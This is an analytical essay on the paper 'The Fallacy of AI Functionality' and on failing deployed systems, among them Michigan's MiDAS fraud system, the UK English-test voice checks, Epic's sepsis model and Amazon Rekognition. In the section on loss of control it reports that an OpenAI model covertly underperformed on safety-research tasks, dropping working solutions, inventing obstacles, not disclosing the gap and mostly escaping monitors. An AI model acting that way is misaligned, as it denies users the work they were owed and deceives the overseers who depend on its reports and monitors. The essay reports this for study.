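# The Fallacy of AI Functionality: harms from AI systems that do not work

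## The paper and its argument that AI is wrongly assumed to work

*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), by Raji, Kumar and colleagues, is a research paper about AI systems that fail at the job people buy or use them for. Its four authors say that critics of AI, as much as its promoters, tend to assume that the systems they debate work. They argue that many do not, and that policymakers should find out whether a system works before they ask whether it is fair, explainable or too powerful. Their first example is Brian Russell, a Michigan electrician who used to collect unemployment benefits between jobs.

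In 2014 a state computer system called MiDAS (the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System) marked Russell as a fraudster. According to Michigan Engineering's *Built by humans. Ruled by computers* (2019), no person reviewed the finding. The state claimed it had overpaid him $4,300, and its 400 percent penalty and 12 percent interest raised the bill to about $22,000. Russell learned of it when his 2015 tax refund disappeared. The state took more than $10,000 from his refunds over two years. During that time he cut back on treatment for his diabetes and lived for a while in a friend's basement. In early 2019 the state had still not reviewed his case, and he expected to have to declare bankruptcy. Raji and colleagues later reported that he did file for bankruptcy and that the state finally cleared him.

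MiDAS caught him with a crude rule. It compared what a claimant had reported with what the former employer had reported. If the two disagreed, for example about income or why the job ended, the system treated the claimant as at fault and sent a questionnaire, often to an address years out of date. If no answer came within ten days, it recorded fraud. None of these steps involves machine learning. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that some of the benefit systems they discuss use none, so "AI" in their paper includes a good deal of ordinary automation.

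*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* counts Russell among more than 20,000 people whom MiDAS wrongly flagged. Other counts are higher. The article that the paper cites for this number, Charette's *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System*, reports a review of 40,195 cases that the system decided alone between October 2013 and September 2015. The fraud finding was wrong in 85 percent of them, or about 34,000. (Charette updated the article in February 2018, so the smaller number may come from an earlier version.) Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, puts the wrongly accused at about 40,000 and the error rate at 93 percent. Claimants sued in 2015. The State of Michigan (2022) announced a settlement seven years later, and a state court approved it in January 2024. The settlement provides $20 million for about 3,000 plaintiffs.

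### Where the argument came from

Inioluwa Deborah Raji of the University of California, Berkeley, and I. Elizabeth Kumar of Brown University wrote the paper with Aaron Horowitz of the American Civil Liberties Union and Andrew Selbst, a legal scholar at the University of California, Los Angeles. They published it at the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Seoul in June 2022. Many of the people whose assumptions they criticise also publish at that conference.

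Raji had sketched the argument a year earlier in an essay for Kaltheuner's collection *Fake AI* (2021). She compared careless algorithm design with the Quebec Bridge, which collapsed during construction in 1907 and killed 75 workers, and with the Chevrolet Corvair, which the consumer advocate Ralph Nader attacked in *Unsafe at Any Speed*. Her examples already included MiDAS. She also described working on an applied machine learning team that deployed models at a client's request even after a live pilot failed. Her main claim, which she supported with examples but no count, was that such systems are "far more likely to cause harm when they do not work" than when they work too well.

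The 2022 paper draws on two earlier ideas. One is "AI snake oil", from *How to recognize AI snake oil*, a 2019 talk by the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan. He granted that AI had made real progress on perception, such as matching faces or turning speech into text, and that it was improving at imitating human judgment, as in spam filtering. But he called predicting social outcomes, such as who will reoffend or do well in a job, "fundamentally dubious". His main evidence was the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest in which 457 researchers tried to predict how children's lives would turn out, using some 13,000 variables on each family. The best models did hardly better than a linear regression that used four variables.

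The other idea is criti-hype, a word coined by Lee Vinsel, a scholar of technology and society, for criticism that accepts inflated claims about a technology and so helps to spread them. For example, a critic who warns that a recommendation algorithm can control how people vote is endorsing the seller's claims about its power. Raji and colleagues point to Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy notorious for targeting voters by personality, whose product turned out to be "barely better than chance" at giving individuals the right personality scores. Vinsel also wrote of "wishful worries", fears that can come true only once the technology works.

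### The functionality assumption

Raji and colleagues call the unstated premise that a system works the functionality assumption, and they look for it across several areas of AI policy. They start with ethics guidelines, using a survey by Anna Jobin and colleagues. Few of the surveyed guidelines acknowledge that AI might not work as advertised. Their writers worry more about bad actors misusing good products and about persuading the public to trust AI; only one guideline suggests making sure that AI meets public expectations. Raji and colleagues see the same slant at NIST, the US standards agency, which sought to define trustworthiness mainly by how willing people are to use a system. They object that this puts the burden on people to trust AI rather than on institutions to build systems that deserve trust.

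People who call for "democratizing" AI, or giving more people and institutions the means to build it, assume that the results will be useful. During the COVID-19 pandemic, there was a worldwide push to relax oversight of data sharing so that more people could develop AI tools. Commentators raised concerns about privacy, security and discrimination, but for some time hardly anyone tested whether the tools were useful.

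"The Fallacy of AI Functionality" criticizes fairness research most sharply. Much of this research looks for a balance between fairness and accuracy, which presumes that the model is accurate without fairness constraints. One early method removed a model's uneven effect on different groups while preserving the order in which it ranked people, which makes sense only if the ranking was meaningful. Auditors of hiring software check the four-fifths rule, under which a protected group's selection rate should be at least 80 percent of the most successful group's. They rarely check whether the software can pick good employees. Another example is a 2016 law article that Selbst, one of the paper's co-authors, wrote with Solon Barocas. It supposed that decisions based on data mining would in many cases be at least statistically valid.

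Whether a right to an explanation assumes that the AI works depends on what the explanation is for. An explanation sought to contest a decision may well reveal that the system does not work. But if a model's outputs are noise, explaining them won't help someone learn how to do better next time. Fears of misuse, such as floods of machine-written disinformation, assume that models are good enough to misuse. Raji and colleagues consider those threats credible, but think they draw attention away from the more mundane hazard of releasing a model that makes mistakes. In their view, fears of losing control of a highly intelligent system assume the most about how well AI works.

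"The Fallacy of AI Functionality" bases this argument on documents that its authors selected. They did not draw a sample or count how often the assumption occurs, and the one systematic survey they rely on was done by others. Failing to mention performance is also weak evidence that a writer assumes the system works, since a fairness researcher may leave validation to another team. The authors acknowledge as exceptions the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on AI in medical software, which strongly emphasizes performance, and the European Union's draft AI Act, which included checks of safety and performance before a product goes on sale. They conclude, more mildly than their title suggests, that policymakers sometimes consider functionality but emphasize it less than other concerns.

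### Does a broken product need weighing?

Raji and colleagues argue that the first question about an AI product should be whether it works. "If a product works, we can weigh its costs and benefits," they write, but if it does not, there are no pros and cons to balance and it should not be on the market. They add that this approach is practical because outsiders can often test performance claims, vendors find measured failures hard to deny, and existing law already covers products that do not work.

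The simple verdict that a system does not work is also a cost-benefit judgment, but an easy one. Using a system makes sense only if its benefit, compared with whatever people would do without it, outweighs the harm and expense it causes. When the benefit is zero, any harm or expense is enough to reject the system, and nobody has to argue about how to value them. This was the case with the New York transit authority's facial recognition pilot, which had a reported error rate of 100 percent, although the programme went ahead anyway. Most systems get some cases right, though, so their benefit has to be weighed against the harm and expense.

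B also depends on the alternative. In Michigan another 22,589 fraud cases had some human involvement, and by Charette's account the finding was wrong in 44 percent of those. Human involvement roughly halved the error rate, but it was still very high. In an interview in Kaltheuner's book, Narayanan says employers' current hiring practice is so poor that even "an elaborate random-number generator" would be an improvement. If he is right, a hiring tool with no predictive power might still save the employer time and treat applicants no worse than before, so B could be above zero even though the tool is snake oil.

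Whether a system works can also depend on whose benefit counts. Michigan's unemployment agency wanted MiDAS to stop improper payments, speed up claims and replace more than 400 workers, and soon declared it a huge success. Suspected fraud rose fivefold, and the agency's takings from it rose from around $3 million to more than $69 million in little more than a year. MiDAS was very effective at raising revenue but useless or worse at detecting fraud.

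Raji and colleagues concede that stakeholders expect different things of a product, and they offer no definition of functionality to settle these disputes. They consider fitness for the intended use, but some intended uses are impossible. Meeting the vendor's claims is also inadequate, because the vendor may have specified the wrong thing, and "meeting stakeholder expectations" would include almost every ethical complaint. They list kinds of failure instead. This is reasonable, but it means that "does it work?" seldom has the yes-or-no answer that the simple verdict needs. The verdict holds for extreme cases, and MiDAS was close to one. For other cases, the argument supports a weaker but still useful rule that people should measure a system's performance before debating anything that presupposes it.

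### Systems that work and still do harm

A system can do exactly what its makers specified and still be dangerous or unjust. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) makes this objection from an engineering perspective. Following the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, Dobbe distinguishes reliability, which a single component can have, from safety, which belongs to the whole system of machines, people and procedures around it. Reliability is not sufficient for safety, because malicious people can use accurate facial recognition to marginalise others reliably. It is also not necessary, since weather models in aviation make wrong predictions, yet flights stay safe because crews have live measurements and training for sudden changes.

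Raji and colleagues can answer the surveillance case because they call functionality a "necessary first step" and a minimum requirement. Even if a face recognition system works, the harder question of whether the police should have it remains. But addressing functionality first carries a risk, because a critic who attacks surveillance for its errors has few arguments left once the vendor fixes them. Narayanan saw this in 2019, when he predicted that face recognition would keep getting more accurate "and that's exactly why we should worry".

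The weather case is harder to answer. If an unreliable forecast can be used safely, unreliability alone cannot disqualify a product. The best reply is that Raji and colleagues use "functionality" more broadly than Dobbe uses "reliability". They count missing safety features, including the lack of a working appeals process, as failures to function. By that definition, the aviation forecasts function because crews can cope with the errors, while MiDAS did not, partly because claimants often had no way to cope with its errors. But judging an appeals process is much harder than measuring an error rate, and ease of measurement was one reason for putting functionality first.

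*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) extends the case to systems that may predict quite well. It covers software that uses machine learning to predict something about a person's future, when someone then uses the prediction to make a decision about that person. This includes bail-risk scores and many hiring tools, but not MiDAS, which applied a fixed rule to past reports. The team reviewed 387 documents, found 47 applications that could fit the definition, and examined eight closely. They report at least partial evidence of the same seven flaws in all eight.

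The flaw that adds most to the 2022 argument is the gap between predicting and deciding. In the February 2023 draft of *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang and colleagues imagine a state that grants driving licences to teenagers according to their predicted accident risk. Accidents fall at first. Then families move to neighbourhoods that the model scores well, and teenagers who pass come to think of themselves as safe drivers, take more risks and cancel the improvement. Something similar can happen in real courts, where setting higher bail because a defendant is predicted to reoffend can make reoffending more likely. A test of predictive accuracy alone would miss this. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), a large group that includes Wang and all three co-authors, have since discussed the same gap.

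Wang and colleagues also note that, across a range of tasks, a good formula that a clerk can work out by hand is about as accurate as machine learning. They shift the burden of proof to developers, arguing that others should treat a system as illegitimate unless its developer can show how it avoids the flaws. In the abstract of the draft, they call the whole category "presumptively illegitimate". In the abstract of the journal version, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) write that their concerns cause it to "fail on its own terms". The second phrase is closer to Raji's position because the standard it refers to is the accuracy, fairness and efficiency that developers advertise.

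### Loss of control, in 2022 and 2026

Raji and colleagues discuss the fear of losing control of AI in one short paragraph. They call the fear "extremely premature" and say that few people dispute this, citing works that include a newspaper article from 2016 and a journal article from 2018. They reason that AI must work before it can pose the danger of working too well.

This judgment of what AI can do has not lasted. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found it with the company's AI model, Claude, as Understanding AI (November 2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the next day the Lean and Mathlib communities (November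 2026) certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The proof is not evidence that anyone is losing control of AI, but it undercuts the paper's reason for setting that question aside, which was that AI was too weak for the question to arise.

The discussion of alignment in "The Fallacy of AI Functionality" also had a weakness from the start. The paper claims that worries about alignment presume the industry can already make AI systems "execute on any clearly declared objectives", so that the main challenge left is choosing the right goal. Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, widely doubt that the industry can do this. They worry about choosing the goal, but also that training may produce a system that pursues something else, however clearly the developers stated what they wanted. On this view, a misaligned system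 does not do its job, so misalignment belongs among the paper's own kinds of failure.

In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI compared its GPT-6 Astra model's results on matched coding tasks, some framed as safety research and some as research to make models more capable. The model completed about 10 percent of the graded items under the safety framing and about 16 percent under the other, and it did not disclose the difference. Staff had seen it drop working solutions and make up obstacles, which OpenAI's monitors mostly missed. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed almost no gap. OpenAI reports that the shortfall was associated with ethical doubts the model had, and that openly refusing would arguably have been right for many such tasks, but it did not find the exact cause.

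Anyone who relied on that model for those tasks got work below its ability, without warning. By the 2022 paper's standard, the model failed to function. But a weak system could not have failed in this way, so the paper's distinction between AI that works too well and AI that does not work leaves out this case.

Their claim about products holds up better. General capability does not show that a particular product works for its intended use. Narayanan made this point in 2019, when he called the Go-playing program AlphaGo a remarkable achievement that had nothing in common with a tool that claims to predict job performance. In *AI Snake Oil*, Narayanan and Kapoor later drew a similar line between generative AI, whose progress they call "genuine and remarkable", and AI that predicts social outcomes. A 2026 model in MiDAS's place might well treat an unanswered questionnaire as very weak evidence.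 That would have helped Russell only if the agency had let the model's assessment affect its decisions, and Charette reports that the agency defended MiDAS against internal warnings while the money came in. None of this supports the phrase "extremely premature", which was a judgment about the whole field.

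## Case reports: 283 incidents and the taxonomy of failures

Raji and colleagues challenge the functionality assumption with a collection of AI failures, sorted by what went wrong. They started from the AIAAIC repository (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies), a public spreadsheet of reported AI failures and disputes to which journalists contribute, which then held over 800 entries. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) reports that by September 2024 the repository had 1,009 incidents and 411 "issues", with subjects including job losses and environmental damage. Many such entries do not involve a malfunctioning product, so the team had to filter them out.

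"The Fallacy of AI Functionality" analyzes 283 cases from 2012 to 2021. The researchers included a case if someone had claimed that the technology was AI, machine learning or data-driven, and if the reported harm came from the technology failing. They focused on the system's own role and set aside what they call "meta" failures, which occur in the infrastructure or environment around it. They divided up the cases, tagged each with the element or cause that had failed, and met between rounds to revise, merge and group the tags. They chose well-known cases from the press and the academic literature as illustrations only after the categories had settled, so the cases in the table below need not be typical of the 283.

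The team classified failures because it had rejected three definitions of functionality: fitness for the intended use, meeting the vendor's claims, and meeting stakeholders' expectations. A list of failures doesn't require a definition, since people can agree that a smoke alarm failed without agreeing on what "working" means for all software. But nobody can show that such a list is complete.

| Group | Type of failure | Case |
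| --- | --- | --- |
| Impossible tasks | Conceptually impossible | Software that claims to detect criminality from a face |
| | Practically impossible | Predictive policing, which needs accurate crime data that do not exist |
| Engineering failures | Design | Voice analysis that accused tens of thousands of UK visa applicants of cheating in an English test |
| | Implementation | Idaho's formula for Medicaid allowances, built after its makers discarded two thirds of the records |
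| | Missing safety features | A Nest smoke alarm that an accidental wave could switch off |
| Post-deployment failures | Robustness | A Google answer that gave people things *not* to do during a seizure as advice |
| | Adversarial attack | 3D-printed masks that fooled face recognition |
| | Unanticipated interaction | Las Vegas police running unsuitable photos through face recognition |
| Communication failures | Falsified or overstated capability | ScaleFactor, whose "AI" bookkeeping was mostly the work of human accountants |
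| | Misrepresented capability | IBM Watson, sold as a remedy for the problems of cancer care |

Impossible tasks differ from the other failures because no repair would help. Researchers at Harrisburg University announced in 2020 that they could predict criminality from a face "with no racial bias". Critics replied in an open letter that appearance and crime are connected only through bias in whom society treats as a criminal. Predictive policing is sound as a concept, but its data are flawed. Victims report some crimes more than others, and police record more crime where they patrol more, so a model trained on police records learns to predict what police will record rather than where crime occurs. This is a failure of construct validity, the degree to which what a system predicts represents what its users care about. Raji and colleagues admit that arguments from impossibility can rest on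 contested philosophical or moral grounds, and that critics may need evidence of other failures to support them.

In 2011 Idaho tried to build a formula to set Medicaid (public health insurance) allowances for people with developmental and intellectual disabilities. Some people's allowances suddenly dropped. When the American Civil Liberties Union of Idaho asked how the state had calculated them, officials called the formula a trade secret, and a class action forced them to disclose it. The formula's makers had thrown out two thirds of their historical records because of entry errors and values that made no sense, and had fitted the formula to the rest.

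In a few cases, it is debatable whether the system failed. Las Vegas police used "non-suitable" photos in almost half of one year's face recognition searches, which makes false matches more likely. The paper counts this as a malfunction, even though it looks like misuse by the officers, because the designers could have built in warnings or error messages.

### How many people did the English test wrongly accuse?

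In February 2014 the BBC programme *Panorama* showed organised cheating at two UK centres that ran an English test for visa applicants. The cheating included fluent speakers taking the speaking test in place of candidates. Educational Testing Service (ETS), the American organisation behind the test, then used new voice recognition software to look for voices that appeared under more than one name. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, cancelled visas based on the results. Raji and colleagues treat this as a design failure that put catching cheats ahead of protecting the innocent, though they say they cannot be sure how the software was tuned.

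"The Fallacy of AI Functionality" quotes a press notice from the National Audit Office, which scrutinises public spending for Parliament. According to the notice, ETS classified 58 percent of 58,459 UK tests, or about 33,900, as invalid. The paper adds that experts' estimates of the error rate ranged from 1 to 30 percent. Assuming one person per test, ETS falsely accused about 340 people if 1 percent of the invalid rulings were wrong, and about 10,200 if 30 percent were.

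The higher number has no basis, because the two percentages measure different things. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the response to cheating in English language tests* (2019) describes the checks, which took place in 2014, not 2015 as the paper states. The software flagged 58,464 of the 66,471 tests taken worldwide. Two trained listeners then checked each flag independently, and ETS reported at least some doubt about 42 percent of them. After further adjustments, ETS declared 33,663 UK tests invalid. So a false accusation normally required the software to make a wrong match and the listeners to uphold it.

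The 30 percent figure covers only mistakes by the human checkers. It comes from an expert whom the National Union of Students hired in 2015. He thought the software might be wrong on 1 to 20 percent of recordings and the checkers on up to 30 percent, and he estimated that up to 2,000 people were wrongly identified. He probably multiplied the two rates, since 20 percent of 30 percent is 6 percent, and 6 percent of 33,663 is about 2,020. This assumes that the software and the checkers erred independently. Bad audio could have misled both, and he found half of the few recordings he heard too poor for voice analysis, so the true number could exceed 2,000.

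The 1 percent figure describes the final rulings, made after human listeners had checked the software's flags. In 2016 the Home Office's expert estimated that well under 1 percent of the people ETS accused were innocent, or fewer than about 350. He assumed that the software had the same 2 percent error rate as in a pilot on a different ETS test, and argued that the listeners, who rejected 42 percent of its flags, were strict enough to have caught most of the errors. But the rejections could also mean that the software made more errors than he assumed. If even a tenth of them were correct, more than 4 percent of its flags were wrong, more than double the rate he assumed.

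Neither expert knew which software ETS had used or how well its listeners performed, and ETS had run no pilot or control group for this test. The two estimates, under 350 and up to 2,000, are therefore informed guesses. Appeal results don't settle the number either. The Fallacy of AI Functionality notes that only 3,600 of 12,500 appeals succeeded, but the National Audit Office reports that people suspected of cheating won about 40 percent of the appeals heard in court. They often won on human rights grounds such as family life. Of the first 385 appeals that the Home Office lost, the appellant proved their innocence in 17 percent, and cheating was not proven in another 57 percent.

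Many of the accused very probably did cheat. Of the tests that ETS ruled invalid, 92 percent had scores typical of fluent speakers, while the tests it cleared had a normal spread of scores. But 100 of the invalid speaking tests scored below the level required for study in the UK, which would be odd if hired experts had taken them. The Home Office had not investigated such anomalies, and for two years it revoked visas without expert advice on the voice evidence. By March 2019, at least 11,000 people who had taken the test had left the country, including about 2,500 who were forcibly removed, though some may have left for unrelated reasons.

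### What a list of failures cannot show

The paper opens by stating that deployed AI systems "often do not work", but its case collection cannot support the word "often". Calculating a failure rate requires a count of failures and a count of all the systems in use, and the repository provides only an incomplete count of failures. The 283 cases were also selected because they were failures. Dividing them by the 800 entries would not give a failure rate either, because those entries are themselves reports of things going wrong or causing controversy. The cases do establish that real institutions have bought and relied on systems that failed in each of these ways, which is a good reason not to presume that a system works just because someone has deployed it.

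Incident data also depend on which failures reach the press. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes the route into a database as a funnel. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure, record it and report it, and then the report has to reach the database and fall within its scope. Dramatic, obviously AI-related harms to vocal English-speaking victims are most likely to get through. Less noticeable errors tend to drop out early. Brian Russell, the Michigan electrician, learned that a computer had marked him as a fraudster only when his tax refund disappeared. The people in Idaho noticed because their cuts were large. If a formula had underpaid everyone by 3 percent, the error might never have been recorded as an incident. The data may therefore exaggerate spectacular failures and understate the mundane ones that *The Fallacy of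 AI Functionality* is most concerned with.

The incident data are also skewed geographically. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) breaks down AIAAIC incidents by country, with 46.9 percent in the United States and 6.5 percent in Britain, the next highest. The similar AI Incident Database relies almost entirely on English-language media, and *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) warns that such data typically reflect reporting behaviour more than how often incidents happen. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) covers 1,901 incidents and still lists the same bias towards large, English-speaking companies among its limitations.

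The sorting is also hard to check. Raji and colleagues do not report how many of the 283 cases fell under each type, so readers cannot tell how common impossible tasks were. They also give no measure of how often two people tagging the same case separately would agree. Later trackers provide more detail. The MIT AI Risk Repository, for example, shows yearly counts of incidents by kind of risk and a confidence level for each classification.

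Agreement would probably have been difficult, because the types overlap. The Idaho formula appears under both implementation failures and missing safety features, since the officials who heard appeals felt unqualified to question its results. The English test could also count as an implementation failure, because it had no pilot. IBM Watson appears under both practical impossibility and misrepresented capability. Under practical impossibility, the paper describes two projects, one that used synthetic patients and produced "unsafe and incorrect" treatment advice, and one on leukaemia records with the MD Anderson cancer centre. Under misrepresented capability, it combines two hospitals in one sentence, which begins "At Memorial-Sloan Kettering" and ends with MD Anderson cancelling its Watson contracts after spending $62 million. The *Forbes* article cited there is headlined "MD Anderson Benches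 IBM Watson", so the spending and the cancellation were MD Anderson's.

Overlap between categories does little harm if the taxonomy serves as a vocabulary, and one case may well involve several kinds of failure. Overlap would matter a great deal, though, to anyone who wanted to count the cases in each category.

### From functionality to reliability

The taxonomy's most prominent reuse came two years later, when the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) reprinted all ten types in a section on "product functionality issues". The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired this review of research, and experts nominated by 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations advised on it. Raji was one of its writers, so the reprint is weak evidence that outsiders had found the taxonomy useful.

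The review applied the types to general-purpose AI, models such as large language models that people can use for many tasks. In 2022, an "impossible task" meant one that no AI built for it could ever do. Bengio's interim report later used the term for a task beyond a particular system's capability, and acknowledged that such limits are hard to pin down. For instance, language models could not answer questions about events after their training until developers let them look things up. The seizure answer has become dated in a similar way. The interim report mentions models that confuse advice for and against an action, but adds that general gains in capability may be correcting this.

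The best example is a communication failure. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored around the top 10 percent on a simulated bar exam, and some lawyers used it at work because they trusted that result. Its ranking fell substantially when researchers changed the test conditions or compared it only with people who had passed on their first attempt. Lawyers who filed documents containing its errors, such as inaccurate citations, faced severe professional consequences.

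The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), published in January 2025, replaced the ten types with "reliability issues" in three categories: made-up content (often called hallucination), failures of common-sense reasoning, and failures of contextual knowledge, such as outdated or wrong medical information. These categories sort failures by the kind of wrong answer a user sees, whereas the 2022 types mostly sort them by cause. Overselling is now part of the explanation, since the report attributes the failures to technical limits and misconceptions about what models can do. The report defines reliability as consistently performing an "intended function", which is close to fitness for the intended use, a definition that Raji and colleagues had rejected. This definition brings back the old problem of systems whose intended function is impossible, such as a face-reading crime detector.

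The next edition came out in February 2026, and Raji was not among its listed contributors. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) judge that AI systems have generally become more reliable, with hallucinations and many other failures less likely than a year before. Mistakes on complex tasks were still common, and no combination of methods made systems reliable enough for critical uses. In one study they cite, models gave potentially harmful answers to 19 percent of medical questions. They also think agents, AI systems that can take actions, add risk because people have fewer chances to step in before a mistake does damage.

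The number of AI failures can rise even as the error rate falls, if use grows fast enough. Bengio and colleagues estimate that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. If the error rate halves while use triples, the number of errors rises by half. Incident counts would not show whether this is happening. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that public interest in AI increases reporting while familiarity reduces it, and suggests that underreporting is by far the larger effect.

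### Do the ten types fit newer failures?

Some of the failures in the 2026 report clearly fit the 2022 taxonomy. An image classifier that fails when the lighting changes has a robustness problem, and the 2022 paper used almost the same example. Prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page for an agent to read, is an adversarial attack. An agent that exposed a user's private image by sending it to an outside tool arguably lacked a safety feature.

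Hallucination, probably the best-known failure of language models, fits the taxonomy less well. One chatbot told bereaved passengers about a reduced fare that did not exist. The robustness category covers changed or unusual conditions, but a model can invent a fare in reply to an ordinary question. The case could go under missing safety features, because nothing checked the answer against the company's real policy, or under misrepresented capability, if someone had sold the chatbot as a source of facts. Both labels describe how people built or sold the chatbot rather than the error itself.

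The taxonomy has no category for failures between agents. Several agents can each pursue their own goal competently and still exhaust a shared resource, or one agent's mistake can spread to the others. Raji and colleagues looked for the fault in a single artefact and set aside failures in its surroundings, so their method would have tended to exclude such cases. The gap may be small in practice for now, because Bengio and colleagues found little evidence of such failures in deployed systems. The covert underperformance that OpenAI reported in GPT-6 Astra is also hard to classify, because the taxonomy sorts failures largely by cause and OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

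## Tests and trials: how deployed AI systems perform when measured

Unlike a list of failures, a test also counts the times a system worked, so it can show how many alerts the system raises for each correct one. Testers can also compare the system with what people did before and with what the seller promised.

### A sepsis alarm in hundreds of hospitals

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, an American medical records company, released a model that scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.76 to 0.83 in the model's information sheet. AUROC is the chance that the model gives a random patient who develops sepsis a higher score than a random patient who does not. Random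 guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1.

Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan carried out an external validation, a test by outsiders on data from a setting the developers had not used. In 2021 they reported an AUROC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019.

Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, and the model caught 843 of these cases, a sensitivity of 33 percent. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, and only 12 percent of these involved sepsis (its positive predictive value), so staff would have had to examine about eight patients to find one with sepsis. The model did beat chance, since alerts on the same number of patients picked at random would have caught 18 percent of cases and been right 7 percent of the time. But doctors were already treating most of the patients it caught. Only 183 of them had not received antibiotics in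 time, or one for every 38 stays with an alert.

Epic's higher number came from a different definition of sepsis. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. Singh's team used a definition closer to that of US health agencies and discarded alerts that came after a clinician had acted. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was not the one that matters to patients. Epic had trained its model to predict when doctors would notice sepsis, which is a problem of construct validity, as in predictive policing.

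A follow-up at the same university supports the explanation that the model relied on doctors' suspicions. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that when researchers gave the model only data from before a patient's first treatment or test for sepsis, its accuracy was no better than a coin toss.

Results also varied between hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals between 2020 and 2022. The model's AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, and the two lowest scores came from the two hospitals with the most sepsis.

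### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and each hospital can tune it on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems. The old version ran in the background, so they could compare the two on the same patients. They set each version's alert threshold so that it caught 60 percent of sepsis cases.

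| | Version 1, Michigan, 2018–19 | Version 1, four systems, 2023–25 | Version 2, four systems, 2023–25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AUROC | 0.63 | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Sensitivity | 33% | 60% (fixed) | 60% (fixed) |
| Positive predictive value | 12% | 7–14% | 13–26% |

Version 2 did better than version 1 at every site, and its AUROC roughly matched the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had claimed. Some of the improvement may come from the definition of sepsis used for scoring, though. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* notes that Epic trained version 2 on a clinical definition called Sepsis-3, and Wong and colleagues scored both versions by that definition.

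The 60 percent figure also overstates the model's sensitivity. Version 2 gives unreliable scores in a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in that window. These patients made up 30 percent of sepsis cases at Michigan, and counting them as missed lowers sensitivity there to about 42 percent. Staff also still face many false alarms. A hospital would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that begins within the next 12 hours. Wong and colleagues did not measure whether using the model improved patients' outcomes.

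Epic said that 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using version 2 in August 2025. More than 100 organizations were still using version 1.

Raji and colleagues cite the 2021 test as evidence that the first version "discriminated against under-represented demographics", but none of the study's main results compares demographic groups. Raji and colleagues may have misread the study's phrase "poor discrimination", a statistical term for a poor ability to tell cases from non-cases, which the AUROC measures. The 2026 study checked version 2 by age, sex, race and ethnicity. Its accuracy varied with how common sepsis was in each group, with no other major gap between groups.

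### Face recognition and the choice of threshold

In July 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Northern California tested Rekognition, a face recognition service that Amazon was marketing to police. The ACLU compared public photos of every member of Congress with 25,000 arrest photos, using Amazon's default settings, at a total cost of $12.33. Rekognition wrongly matched 28 members to people who had been arrested (Snow, 2018, *Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots*).

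Congress has 535 voting members, so about 5 percent of the searches produced a false match. Each search compared one face with 25,000 others, for a total of more than 13 million comparisons. If each of the 28 members matched a single photo, the error rate per comparison was only about two in a million. An error rate that looks negligible when software compares two faces can therefore be serious when police search a database, and the chance of a false match rises as the database grows.

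Nearly 40 percent of the 28 false matches in the ACLU's test of Rekognition were of people of color, who made up about 20 percent of Congress. Rekognition falsely matched roughly 10 percent of members of color and 4 percent of other members. A gap this large would rarely occur by chance, though 28 matches are too few to measure it precisely. The ACLU did not report how often Rekognition finds people who are in the database, so the test provides no estimate of its sensitivity.

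Amazon replied that police should set the confidence threshold, the score above which the software reports a match, at 95 or 99 percent. It also said police should use the tool only to "narrow the field", according to MIT Technology Review's *Lawmakers will look more closely at facial-recognition software*. Raji and colleagues answer that Amazon's own marketing used thresholds of 80 or 85 percent, that the advice to raise them was buried in manuals customers did not read, and that at least one police customer said it had not known to change the default.

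Amazon may well have been right about how to use Rekognition. A stricter threshold would probably have removed many of the 28 false matches, though it would also have missed more real ones. But Amazon was defending Rekognition at a 99 percent threshold with a careful officer checking the results, and a police department that used the default settings had a different system. A test result applies only to a system with particular settings and users, so a seller who wants its product judged on the best settings should make them the default.

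### Crime predictions that nobody followed

Geolitica, known until 2021 as PredPol, sold software that predicted where and when crimes would happen. Its website quoted a police sergeant from Plainfield, New Jersey, about a robbery that took place ten feet from a predicted spot. Readers can't judge the software's accuracy from one success, or from one failure, without knowing how many of its other predictions were wrong.

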